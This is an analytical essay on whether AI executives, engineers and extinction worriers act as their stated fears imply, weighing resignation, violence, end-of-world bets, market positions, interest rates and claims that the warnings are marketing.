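Replaceability is the main reason d can be so small. If an engineer's work adds ten in a million to the risk and a successor's would add nine, the engineer's d is only one in a million. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, agrees that AI researchers who quit would be replaced. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) calls this a "grim fact", whether or not it excuses the researchers who tell themselves so. He thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay extinction slightly.

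The argument is weaker when pay is very high. A company that offers one engineer $20 million when the next candidate would accept $1 million presumably thinks the difference between them matters. The engineer can't easily justify that pay to the employer by being irreplaceable and also tell critics that anyone could do the job. The company may be overpaying, or hiring the engineer mostly to keep them from a rival. Still, a large B is usually a sign that d isn't negligible.

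The number of people who leave also matters. If 10,000 employees each add one in a million, together they add 1%, the same as the chief executive in the table. A company can replace one of them in a month but would struggle to replace them all at once, so a mass departure would probably have more effect than the individual figures added together. An engineer who stays because leaving alone is pointless therefore has a reason to consider leaving with others.

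People disagree about how replaceable leaders are. Yudkowsky says that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, he would be "fired and replaced". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, credits Dario Amodei with more influence on the race to superintelligence than almost anyone else. Both may be right, because a leader can do many things short of shutting the company down. A chief executive whom the board would fire for closing the laboratory might still be able to delay a launch by three months or move a thousand staff to safety work. Each of these choices has its own B and d, and staying in the job doesn't determine any of them. If a leader's d is large mainly because of such decisions, asking why they haven't resigned overlooks most of what they could do.

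Some people treat their own d as zero. Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had held back for years and then realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He preferred to be a participant rather than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as saying that even if the result wasn't going to be good, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Musk wasn't claiming in those remarks that his involvement made anyone safer. If d is zero, any benefit is enough to justify joining in, including the interest of seeing what happens.

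### Staying to lower the risk

The race justification goes further, because it makes d negative. Someone who thinks a worse person or company would take their place believes their presence lowers the risk, so the inequality holds at any V. The more they care about the catastrophe, the more reason they have to stay, which is the opposite of what "If they believed it, they would stop" assumes.

Sean Goedecke's blog post *They really do think AI might kill everyone* explains why many AI researchers think it makes sense to build a technology they fear. They expect the first system that can improve itself to pull so far ahead that it can stop all the others, and they think an AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it. On that view, the best thing a careful person can do is build that system first. Altman gave a political version of this argument in 2023, when he wrote that a misaligned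 superintelligence could do grievous harm and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead could too.

Cal Newport doesn't believe in superintelligence, but writes in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that talking to sources connected to the companies led to the view that futurist beliefs drive much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. Newport doesn't find this sincerity reassuring. The testimony is useful because Newport has no wish to flatter the companies, though it comes from unnamed sources.

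A reason that would justify every competitor deserves suspicion, and the industry's history supports that suspicion. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each company added another competitor while believing it would be the careful one.

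A new developer can be more careful than its rival and still increase the overall risk. Suppose a lone developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival with a 10% chance joins. If each is equally likely to finish first and nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 15%. But competition makes both hurry, and if hurrying adds six percentage points to each developer's risk, the overall risk rises to 21%. People who agree about which company is more careful can therefore disagree about whether it should exist, depending on how much risk they think competition adds.

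Leaving later may not undo the damage. If the newcomer closes and other competitors keep the first developer hurrying, the risk rises to 26%. So founding the company could have been a mistake, and closing it now could be one too. A critic who says Anthropic should never have started and an employee who says it shouldn't stop could both be right.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that fear of China in particular led people to build AI. If Anyone Builds It points out that OpenAI's founders didn't give this reason at the start, and that someone who thought both outcomes would be terrible would at least bring up an international treaty. The founders' early statements show that China wasn't the original motive, but people can find a good reason later. Failing to mention a treaty is stronger evidence against anyone who constantly talks about the race but never about ending it.

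Häggström's nearest precedent for knowingly risking everything is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project had started as a race against Germany, yet it went ahead with the test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The physicists thought the risk was tiny, so the case is weak evidence about people who put the risk at 25%. It does show that serious people can acknowledge a chance of ending all life and carry on, and that a project that begins as a race can continue after the race is over.

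### Gambling on a longer life

Some people may accept the risk because they hope AI will cure ageing. Suppose someone has 40 years left and thinks advanced AI has a 25% chance of killing them soon. If they care only about their expected years of life, the gamble is worth taking when success would give them more than about 53 years (40 ÷ 0.75). By the same reasoning, someone who thinks success would bring centuries of life should be eager to take it.

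Here the overall probability does matter, because the choice is whether to have the technology at all. One engineer's contribution is tiny, but that scales down the hoped-for gain and the danger in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

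The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction by AI a serious subject, applies similar reasoning to everyone now alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people die every day. If ageing stopped and people died only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching at once is better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies and 40 is the average number of years people have left without superintelligence. This is true for any risk below about 97%.

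That threshold depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Most people also value the next ten years more than ten years a millennium away, and few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a formula from health economics. Applied to the simple comparison, it lowers the 97% threshold to about 93% and raises the 53 years in the selfish gamble to about 59.

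Comparing "now" with "never" also favours haste more than any other comparison. Suppose four more years of safety work would cut the risk from 25% to 10%. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 10% of people would die while waiting, so the chance of reaching the long life would be 81% with the delay and 75% without it. A healthy engineer of 35 is much less likely than that to die within four years, so waiting would improve their odds even more. The selfish gamble is therefore a good reason to want superintelligence eventually, but a poor reason for young, healthy people to race, unless they expect the extra time to improve safety very little. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, and that it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it.

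The calculation leaves out future generations. In a reply to a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he wouldn't endorse this way of counting all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a better view. An engineer who accepted it fully might honestly warn of a 25% risk and still refuse to press even the free magic button, if pressing it meant that AI would never arrive.

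### Believing without minding

For a few people, V is close to zero because they wouldn't consider humanity's replacement a great loss. *If Anyone Builds It* retells an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page said that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win, and called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs killed everyone, given that humans had replaced earlier species. A forum post of *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* summarizes Eth's list of reasons researchers stay, which includes the belief that advanced AI is worth building even if it causes extinction.

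These people may fully believe in the danger, but they aren't concerned about it, and they have usually said so openly. The stopping test goes wrong with them because a critic sees that they don't stop and concludes that they don't believe in the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it's far more common for people to dislike the idea of extinction but hardly react to it. In 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely end the world, but that "there will be great companies" before it did. They write in If Anyone Builds It that they find no grief or horror in that sentence, and they suspect that many executives accept the arguments in the abstract without expecting their own friends and children to die. In terms of the inequality, such people would say that humanity's survival is priceless but act as if V were modest.

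A person's mood is poor evidence of whether they sincerely fear the technology. Surgeons and soldiers joke about death without doubting that it happens. Someone who felt intense fear every working day would probably leave or break down, so the people who remain will tend to be calm whatever they believe.

### Taking risks with other people's lives

Häggström's main objection to all these reasons is that nobody asked the people at risk. He imagines a taxi driver with a family in the back who proposes to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. AI offers far larger benefits, but it endangers eight billion people instead of the four in the car, nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, and the people at risk, unlike the passengers, have not been asked.

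Häggström calls Bostrom's silence about consent elitist. He doesn't demand that each person agree, since giving everyone a veto would rule out almost any large project. In 2025 he asked for democratic consent from a well-informed public, and in his later reply to Bostrom he asked for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people would accept a serious chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

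The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits AI might bring. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. An executive who weighs B and d one release at a time could make the same mistake.

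Defenders of the race justification might change the story. Suppose another taxi is waiting, and its driver will certainly take the family over the bridge at a 2% risk if the first driver won't do it at 1%. The first driver's jump then makes the family safer, but they would still expect him to tell them about the other taxi and to help them get out of both if possible. So the race justification can excuse taking part, but not failing to ask the people at risk.

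This is a persuasive argument about what developers ought to do, but it shows less about whether they are sincere. A driver who jumps the bridge against the family's wishes may be honest about the 1%, and frightened too. He is reckless, which is arguably worse than lying about the odds. The exception is someone who says it is always wrong to endanger people without their consent. The size of B is irrelevant to that principle, so staying contradicts it unless they believe their work makes others safer.

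### Why the absence of violence proves nothing

Under a cruder version of the test, sincere believers would resort to violence, not just resign. Goedecke reports that after the Anthropic resignation in September 2026, some people thought the warnings couldn't be genuine because anyone who really believed them would be bombing data centres. In April, *It’s going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) had approvingly quoted a passage arguing that using force to stop AI "would be a rational action" if the executives' statements were true.

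Days before, someone had allegedly acted on such beliefs. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, alleges that a 20-year-old travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of an AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at a home and tried to set fire to a related business. The home was Altman's. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that officials found a document whose author wanted to "show that I am fully sincere in my message".

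Not doing something is evidence of insincerity only if a sincere person would probably have done it. A sincere person would probably do it only if they thought it would work and was permissible. Nearly everyone who fears AI thinks violence wouldn't work or isn't permissible, and most think both.

Yudkowsky argues mainly that violence wouldn't work, because a halt has to hold everywhere. A superintelligence built in another country would be just as deadly, and if one company collapsed, others would buy its chips. Being desperate wouldn't make violence effective, just as it wouldn't make killing puppies cure a child's cancer. *You can't trust violence* adds that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent and make international cooperation harder.

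The evidence that violence backfires is thinner than these writers suggest. *You can’t trust violence* acknowledges that the best-known research concerns campaigns for independence or regime change, which may not carry over to AI policy. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites a 2021 meta-analysis of studies in which people read news reports about protests. Reports of peaceful protest made readers view the cause more favourably, by a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports of violent protest had no reliable effect either way. But the test fails even if violence merely doesn't help, because a believer who sees that it wouldn't save anyone has no reason to use it.

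Other commenters on Yudkowsky's essay were uneasy about opposing violence on the grounds that it doesn't work, because this could suggest that murder would be fine if it did. Yudkowsky has denied holding that view. In *Terrorism is bad actually*, nablatheta gives a moral reason that doesn't depend on whether violence would succeed. People throughout history have thought that their own cause mattered most, and if all of them had turned to violence, everyone would have been worse off. Someone who accepts this will refrain from violence however certain they are about AI, so their restraint doesn't prove that their concern is insincere.

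On other issues, people don't usually treat nonviolence as a sign of insincerity. Most people who think abortion is the killing of children have never attacked a clinic, and their opponents rarely conclude that they are pretending. Yudkowsky points to the people who feared nuclear war after 1945. They worked for international controls, and they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to show how worried they were, because that wouldn't have stopped countries from acquiring bombs.

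Lawful acts are a fairer test of sincerity. Yudkowsky's organization has published a draft treaty that would gather the specialized chips needed for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. A worried engineer who thinks such a treaty would work can support it without harming anyone, so refusing to support it counts against their sincerity in a way that refusing to commit violence doesn't. An engineer who thinks the treaty is hopeless can consistently stay silent about it, but should be able to name something else they would support.

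## Do people who expect catastrophe bet and invest accordingly?

Someone who expects catastrophe has fewer reasons to refuse a bet than to refuse to resign, because a bet is lawful, hurts nobody and needs no employer's permission. The George Mason University economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan have pressed this point for years. Cowen wants worried people to bet in the financial markets. *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, suggests that they bet against shares or on market volatility, and send the profits to Somalia for the few years before the world ends. Caplan offers to bet against them himself, and has twice made a bet on the end of the world.

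### Collecting before the end

Suppose Alice thinks everyone will be dead in a year and Bob doesn't. If they bet $100 at even odds, Alice either loses $100 or dies, so she should refuse however certain she is, and her refusal is no evidence of what she believes. *Betting on bad futures* describes an alternative that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. Bob in effect lends Alice money today, and she repays it with interest only if the world still exists at the end of the year.

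Caplan (2017) announced a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken permanent control. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI that they control. The full terms are in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to mention in the announcement that Yudkowsky would much rather the world survived, and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets to make that happen. He was presumably joking, at least in part, but people do bet for reasons other than profit.

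### What the $100 reveals

Let p be the chance that AI ends the world before 2030, and r the yearly rate, after inflation, at which Yudkowsky prefers money now to money later. The bet is worth taking if

100 > (1 − p) × 200 ÷ (1 + r)^13,

which is the same as p > 1 − (1 + r)^13 ÷ 2. If r is zero, he needs to think doom is at least 50% likely. If r is 5%, about 6% is enough. At 5.5% the bet is an ordinary loan at a fair price, and even someone who thinks there is no risk at all breaks even. Caplan sees it in much the same way, and regards it primarily as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

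So the bet is consistent with a p(doom) of either 6% or 99%, and an outsider who doesn't know Yudkowsky's r can't tell which he has. Many people borrow on credit cards at more than 5.5% above inflation for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The deadline also matters, because someone who puts the risk at 90% by 2050 but only 3% by 2030 should probably turn the bet down, even though they are far more pessimistic overall than someone who puts it at 20%, all of it before 2030.

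Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second, more revealing bet. He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. As Caplan points out, he now stands to double his money in under four years, while anyone who expects AI to kill everyone should think he is more likely to lose than he was in 2017. The table shows how likely doom must be for each bet to be worth taking, assuming Colbourn's lasts exactly four years.

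| Yearly discount rate after inflation | Yudkowsky's bet (13 years) | Colbourn's bet (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |

Colbourn must think catastrophe before 2030 is quite likely, value the publicity, or be extremely impatient for money. The publicity probably matters. The bet amounts to borrowing at about 19% a year above inflation, while a homeowner could get a mortgage for far less, and extinction would cancel that debt too. Colbourn has also taken a €10,000 bet of this kind, and argued that a smaller sum wouldn't have had the same impact. These bets make more sense as costly signals than as ways to raise money.

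Caplan says nobody else tried to make the same bet with him between 2017 and 2026. This is weak evidence that the many people who didn't are insincere, because the pessimist in a prepaid bet gains only by spending the money before the world ends. If they set it aside for repayment, they gain almost nothing, and if they spend it, the optimist has to rely on repayment from someone who isn't planning for a future. A well-paid engineer who doesn't need an extra $250 has little to gain either way.

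### Shorts, puts and volatility

Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back more cheaply. The journalist Tom Chivers objected that this would be a terrible idea for someone with his views. He thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone, so shorting would lose him money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replies in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that Chivers can keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts, options that pay only if the market falls a long way. Cowen thinks most of the bad scenarios involve a visible disaster along the way, during which the holder could cash in. He argues that people's short positions, explicit or implicit, reveal what they really believe. Owning shares in the chipmaker Nvidia doesn't impress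 him, because people who are totally wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on them.

He is right that owning Nvidia shares proves little, but how much the puts would prove depends on what they are worth to a sincere worrier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's worth of puts costs $10,000 and would pay $300,000 in a crash, a fair price if ordinary crashes come about once in 30 years. The worrier gives extinction a 10% chance over the next decade, or about 1% a year, and thinks a third of such catastrophes would begin with a crash slow enough to cash in on. This raises the yearly chance of a payout by a third of a percentage point, which adds $1,000 to the value of the puts. The seller's profit margin could easily cancel that gain. By the same reasoning, the puts would be worth nearly $17,000 to someone who gives extinction a 50% chance over the decade, so that person has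 much less excuse for not buying them.

Cowen suggests treating puts that never pay as a mistaken insurance policy. But people usually insure against events that would leave them needing money, such as a house fire. A payout of $300,000 a few months before extinction would be worth much less than the same sum after a fire, unless it could help prevent extinction.

Some worriers told Cowen that catastrophe would come as a complete surprise, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions. He replied that they were in effect predicting that their arguments would never persuade another investor, and asked why they held the view now if 20 more years of evidence wouldn't convince anyone else. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, was at first somewhat sympathetic to Cowen's argument, and imagined asking a bank to design an "AI Collapse Linked Note". He came to agree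 with the worriers only that a person who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on, and complained that a belief in such a sudden catastrophe is unfalsifiable.

Cowen's reply also assumes that share prices would fall if investors came to fear extinction, which isn't obvious. An investor newly convinced of a 10% risk has nowhere safer to put the money, since extinction would make bonds and cash worthless too. Fear of regulation, however, may lower share prices. AI shares fell sharply in early November 2026, and Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, links the fall to worries about tighter permits and rules for data centres. Someone who expected public alarm to lead to a clampdown could have profited from the fall. That would have been a bet on politics, but Cowen is right to the extent that investors can trade on some of the events leading to a catastrophe.

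Cowen's other suggestion is to buy volatility, which means holding an asset that gains value when prices swing sharply. This fits a forecast of either great wealth or disaster better than shorting does, but it can be expensive to hold for years. Funds that bet on volatility usually have to keep replacing expiring contracts with more expensive ones, and one of them, VIXM, lost about 90% of its value in around five years. Someone who correctly expects upheaval at some point in the next 20 years could run out of money before it happens.

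Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as to buy Nvidia. Some prominent ones recommend options that pay if the whole market soars, the opposite of Cowen's puts. Yglesias thinks this makes sense because they agree with the optimists that AI will be hugely powerful, and the investor who really disagrees with them is the one who thinks AI is a bubble.

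### Borrowing and not saving

Caplan thinks people who expect AI to end the world would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years if they took their own view seriously, but he has never met anyone who claims to be doing so. Borrowing avoids the problem with puts, because the borrower has the money from the start and markets don't have to fall. In an extreme example from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and expects the same income as now if it survives. If they borrow $10 without interest, they expect to repay only $5 on average, and borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%.

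With less extreme beliefs, most of this incentive disappears. A 10% risk over a decade, roughly the figure Evan Hubinger gave, justifies paying about one percentage point more in annual interest than one otherwise would. Americans in their early sixties have about a 1% chance of dying in any given year, and few of them respond by borrowing all they can. A 50% risk over the decade justifies about seven points more, and it would be odd for someone who believed that not to consider a bigger mortgage. But they would still have a 50% chance of surviving and having to repay the debt. Campaigners who had spent their pensions in expectation of catastrophe would also find it harder to get a hearing from a senator.

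Borrowing to pay for a lavish last party would, like a bet, show only that the borrower believes catastrophe is coming. Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing to pay for AI safety research now, which on a large scale would be a much better test of sincere concern.

Whether someone saves for old age is the mildest of these tests. The psychologist Paul Bloom has described meeting a computer scientist who told an audience that AI was 99% likely to wipe out humanity within ten years or so, but who ducked questions about whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education. Those are fair questions for someone who puts the risk at 99%, but a 10% risk hardly changes the case for saving, because it only reduces the expected value of a dollar put into a pension to about 90 cents. People do respond when they are convinced that their lives will be short. Chow and colleagues cite research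 finding that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But carriers of that gene are almost certain to become ill.

Some people say they've stopped saving because of AI. A reader of Strange Loop Canon had met several who were proud of it, but wasn't sure how much of this was principle, since people have always found reasons not to save. Not saving wouldn't show fear anyway, because someone who expects AI to make everyone rich has as little reason to save for retirement as someone who expects to die.

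### What interest rates show

If enough people expected the end and acted as Caplan thinks they should, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. Chow and colleagues used this to test what markets as a whole expect. They start from the Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how much people prefer the present to the future, partly because they may not live to see the future, and σ measures how much they dislike being poor at one time and rich at another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, a common benchmark for an AI boom, gives 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ, so interest rates should rise whether people expect AI to cause extinction or rapid growth.

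At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues fed their model a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 2–4% each year, and assumed a 15% chance that such AI would kill everyone. The model gave a rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% in a world without transformative AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points. Either investors thought such short timelines very unlikely, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by shorting government bonds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly that he had done this, so at least one prominent person worried about AI risk had passed a version of Cowen's test.

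The model predicted an interest rate of 5.8% if transformative AI was certain not to kill everyone and 6.3% if it was certain to. Interest rates therefore can't distinguish people who expect extinction from people who expect riches. Low rates also didn't show that the worriers were pretending, because private investors held about $17 trillion of US government debt, and a few thousand worried people could have borrowed to the limit without noticeably moving rates.

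Rates have risen a good deal since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but said it was still nothing like what one would expect if markets believed what people in San Francisco believe. The rate reached 2.973% at an August auction, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) reports that the ten-year rate, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, had reached 2.95% by early December. In the Chow model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points to the 30-year rate, and a 45% chance adds about three. So even if AI had caused the whole rise of roughly 1.4 points, it would imply a chance of between 20% and 30%. Someone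 worried about AI who had shorted a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds at the end of 2022 would have seen its price fall by about a quarter, before interest and fees.

AI probably caused only part of the rise in long-term interest rates, if any. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and more to inflation and government deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimated that the long-run real rate had risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but had fallen by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around important AI releases.

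*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) also found that long-term yields fell around the dates of 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls mostly came around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. The Chow argument implies that yields should have risen. In the simplest model, the falls mean that investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, which would be a strange response to faster progress in AI.

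Economists have since offered other explanations. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls nearly to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that good news about AI may enrich people who own risky assets while leaving those who buy safe bonds expecting to be poorer, so they save more. In Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), Cowen had doubted that AI must raise rates, because the owners of capital don't capture most of the gains from fundamental inventions. Since specialists disagree about which way rates should move, an engineer who worries about AI but hasn't shorted government bonds may still be sincere.

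### The shares that developers' staff own

People who work at frontier developers usually own a lot of their company's shares, because they are partly paid in them. An employee who fears extinction can have good reason to keep those shares, although critics sometimes treat keeping them as proof that the employee doesn't believe the warnings. For example, if a share is worth $100 today, an engineer who thinks AI is harmless might expect it to reach $120. A second engineer might see a 25% chance that everyone will die and a 75% chance that the share will reach $500. To the second engineer, the share is worth 0.75 × $500 = $375 on average, while $100 in cash is worth 0.75 × $100 = $75. The share would be worth five times as much as the cash even if the risk were 1% or 90%, because extinction makes both worthless. Both engineers therefore have a reason to keep their shares, and the one who fears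 extinction has the stronger reason.

Andrews and Farboodi's study also relies on the fact that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on the futures in which money still has value. A person's p(doom) should therefore affect how much they spend or give away now, but not whether they keep the rest in AI shares or government bonds. An engineer who sells shares to pay for safety research this year shows some fear of extinction, because any money left unspent when it happens is wasted, but selling them to buy bonds doesn't show this fear. For the same reason, the timing of founders' pledges to give away their wealth matters as well as the size.

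Unlike extinction, a catastrophe that people survive gives worried employees of an AI company a reason to sell some of their shares. If an AI disaster killed thousands and the government then shut the company down, its shares would be worthless while cash kept its value. But a financial adviser would recommend selling some shares to anyone whose salary and savings depend on a single employer, so a sale doesn't show that an employee is worried about AI. Keeping shares doesn't show that an employee is unworried either, because some employees can't sell yet and others would forfeit shares if they left.

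In one bet, Holden Karnofsky, who has worked at the frontier developer Anthropic, stands to win $5,000 from Caplan if AI transforms the world economy by the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that Karnofsky hasn't decided whether the change will be dramatically good or bad, and the bet covers both. The bet is evidence that Karnofsky believes in AI's power, which few people doubted, but it shows little about whether he fears it.

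Pension contributions, mortgages and most gifts are private, so the public can't check how ordinary employees behave. Directors and senior executives of companies listed in the United States have to report trades in their own company's shares within two business days, so those at a listed frontier developer would be easier to follow. But the reports don't cover what the seller did with the money. Researchers could learn more by surveying employees of one company, at similar pay and of similar age, about their p(doom) and the share of their income that they save, spend and give away. If those who said 50% by 2035 were putting just as much into their pensions as those who said 1%, it would be hard to believe that the two groups' expectations differed as much as their answers.

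## Are the warnings marketing?

Warnings are public, unlike most savings and pensions, so outsiders can check who gives them, when and to whom. They can therefore test the most popular cynical explanation for the warnings, which is that talk of extinction sells AI.

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the warnings are marketing. In December 1953, executives of several cigarette companies met at New York's Plaza Hotel and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives use a new tactic, untried even by the nuclear industry, of talking about a future danger so large that present harms look minor.

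Warnings of extinction could help a developer sell its products, since a system powerful enough to end civilization could presumably also do routine office work. They also draw attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and false information, which politicians were discussing in early 2023 while the European Union negotiated its AI Act. And if politicians believe the technology is so dangerous that only its makers can control it, they may let the makers write the rules, or may set rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

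Kayser-Bril finds that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act. This sequence suggests that the companies influenced officials, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the earlier documents and the speech, and would have changed officials' idea of the risks whatever the companies wanted.

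An executive can believe a warning and also notice that it's good for business, so evidence that it's profitable to warn people doesn't show that the warnings are insincere. The claim worth testing is that the warnings exist because they are good for business. If so, companies that stand to profit from AI should generally issue them and aim them at people with money to spend. The warnings should also get louder as more money depends on them, and disappear in private, where there is nobody to sell to. The last prediction is the most useful, because sincere people would keep worrying in private, whereas their warnings might also get louder as AI systems became more capable.

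### Leaders who play the danger down

In Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely compared what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about extinction as of the end of 2024. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. If fear of extinction served their interests, their leaders should have been spreading it, but only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI could end humanity.

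| Company | What its leader said | Its interest in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid (2016) | Builds models and gives many of them away |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving (2023) | Invested billions in OpenAI and sells its models |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" (2018) | Invested billions in Anthropic and sells its models |
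| Nvidia | Jensen Huang had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven (2023) | Makes most of the chips |

Nvidia is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are marketing. Its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, perhaps the largest gain anyone made from the AI boom, while its chief executive told people there was nothing to fear.

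One reader of Lovely's article objected that the companies have different market strategies. Meta gives its models away, so it benefits if people think they're harmless. OpenAI keeps its models private and sells access to them, so it benefits if people think powerful models are too dangerous to give away. The reader cited research on GitHub and OpenAI, which both have close ties to Microsoft. GitHub defended open-source AI against regulation, while OpenAI argued that models above a certain threshold shouldn't be open.

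This explains Meta's position well, but Microsoft's and Amazon's less well, because both were selling the closed models of companies that warned about extinction. They may have been content to let those partners give the warnings. Nadella did concede in early 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem", and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. Lovely's comparison is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against the idea that a few newcomers used warnings to set themselves apart.

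Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. The account is second-hand, but if it's accurate, Zuckerberg, who ran a very successful advertising business, saw talk of extinction as bad publicity.

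### Before there was anything to sell

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI didn't exist until that December, so he had no AI product to advertise. Lovely would bet that what the founders said a decade ago is close to what they thought then.

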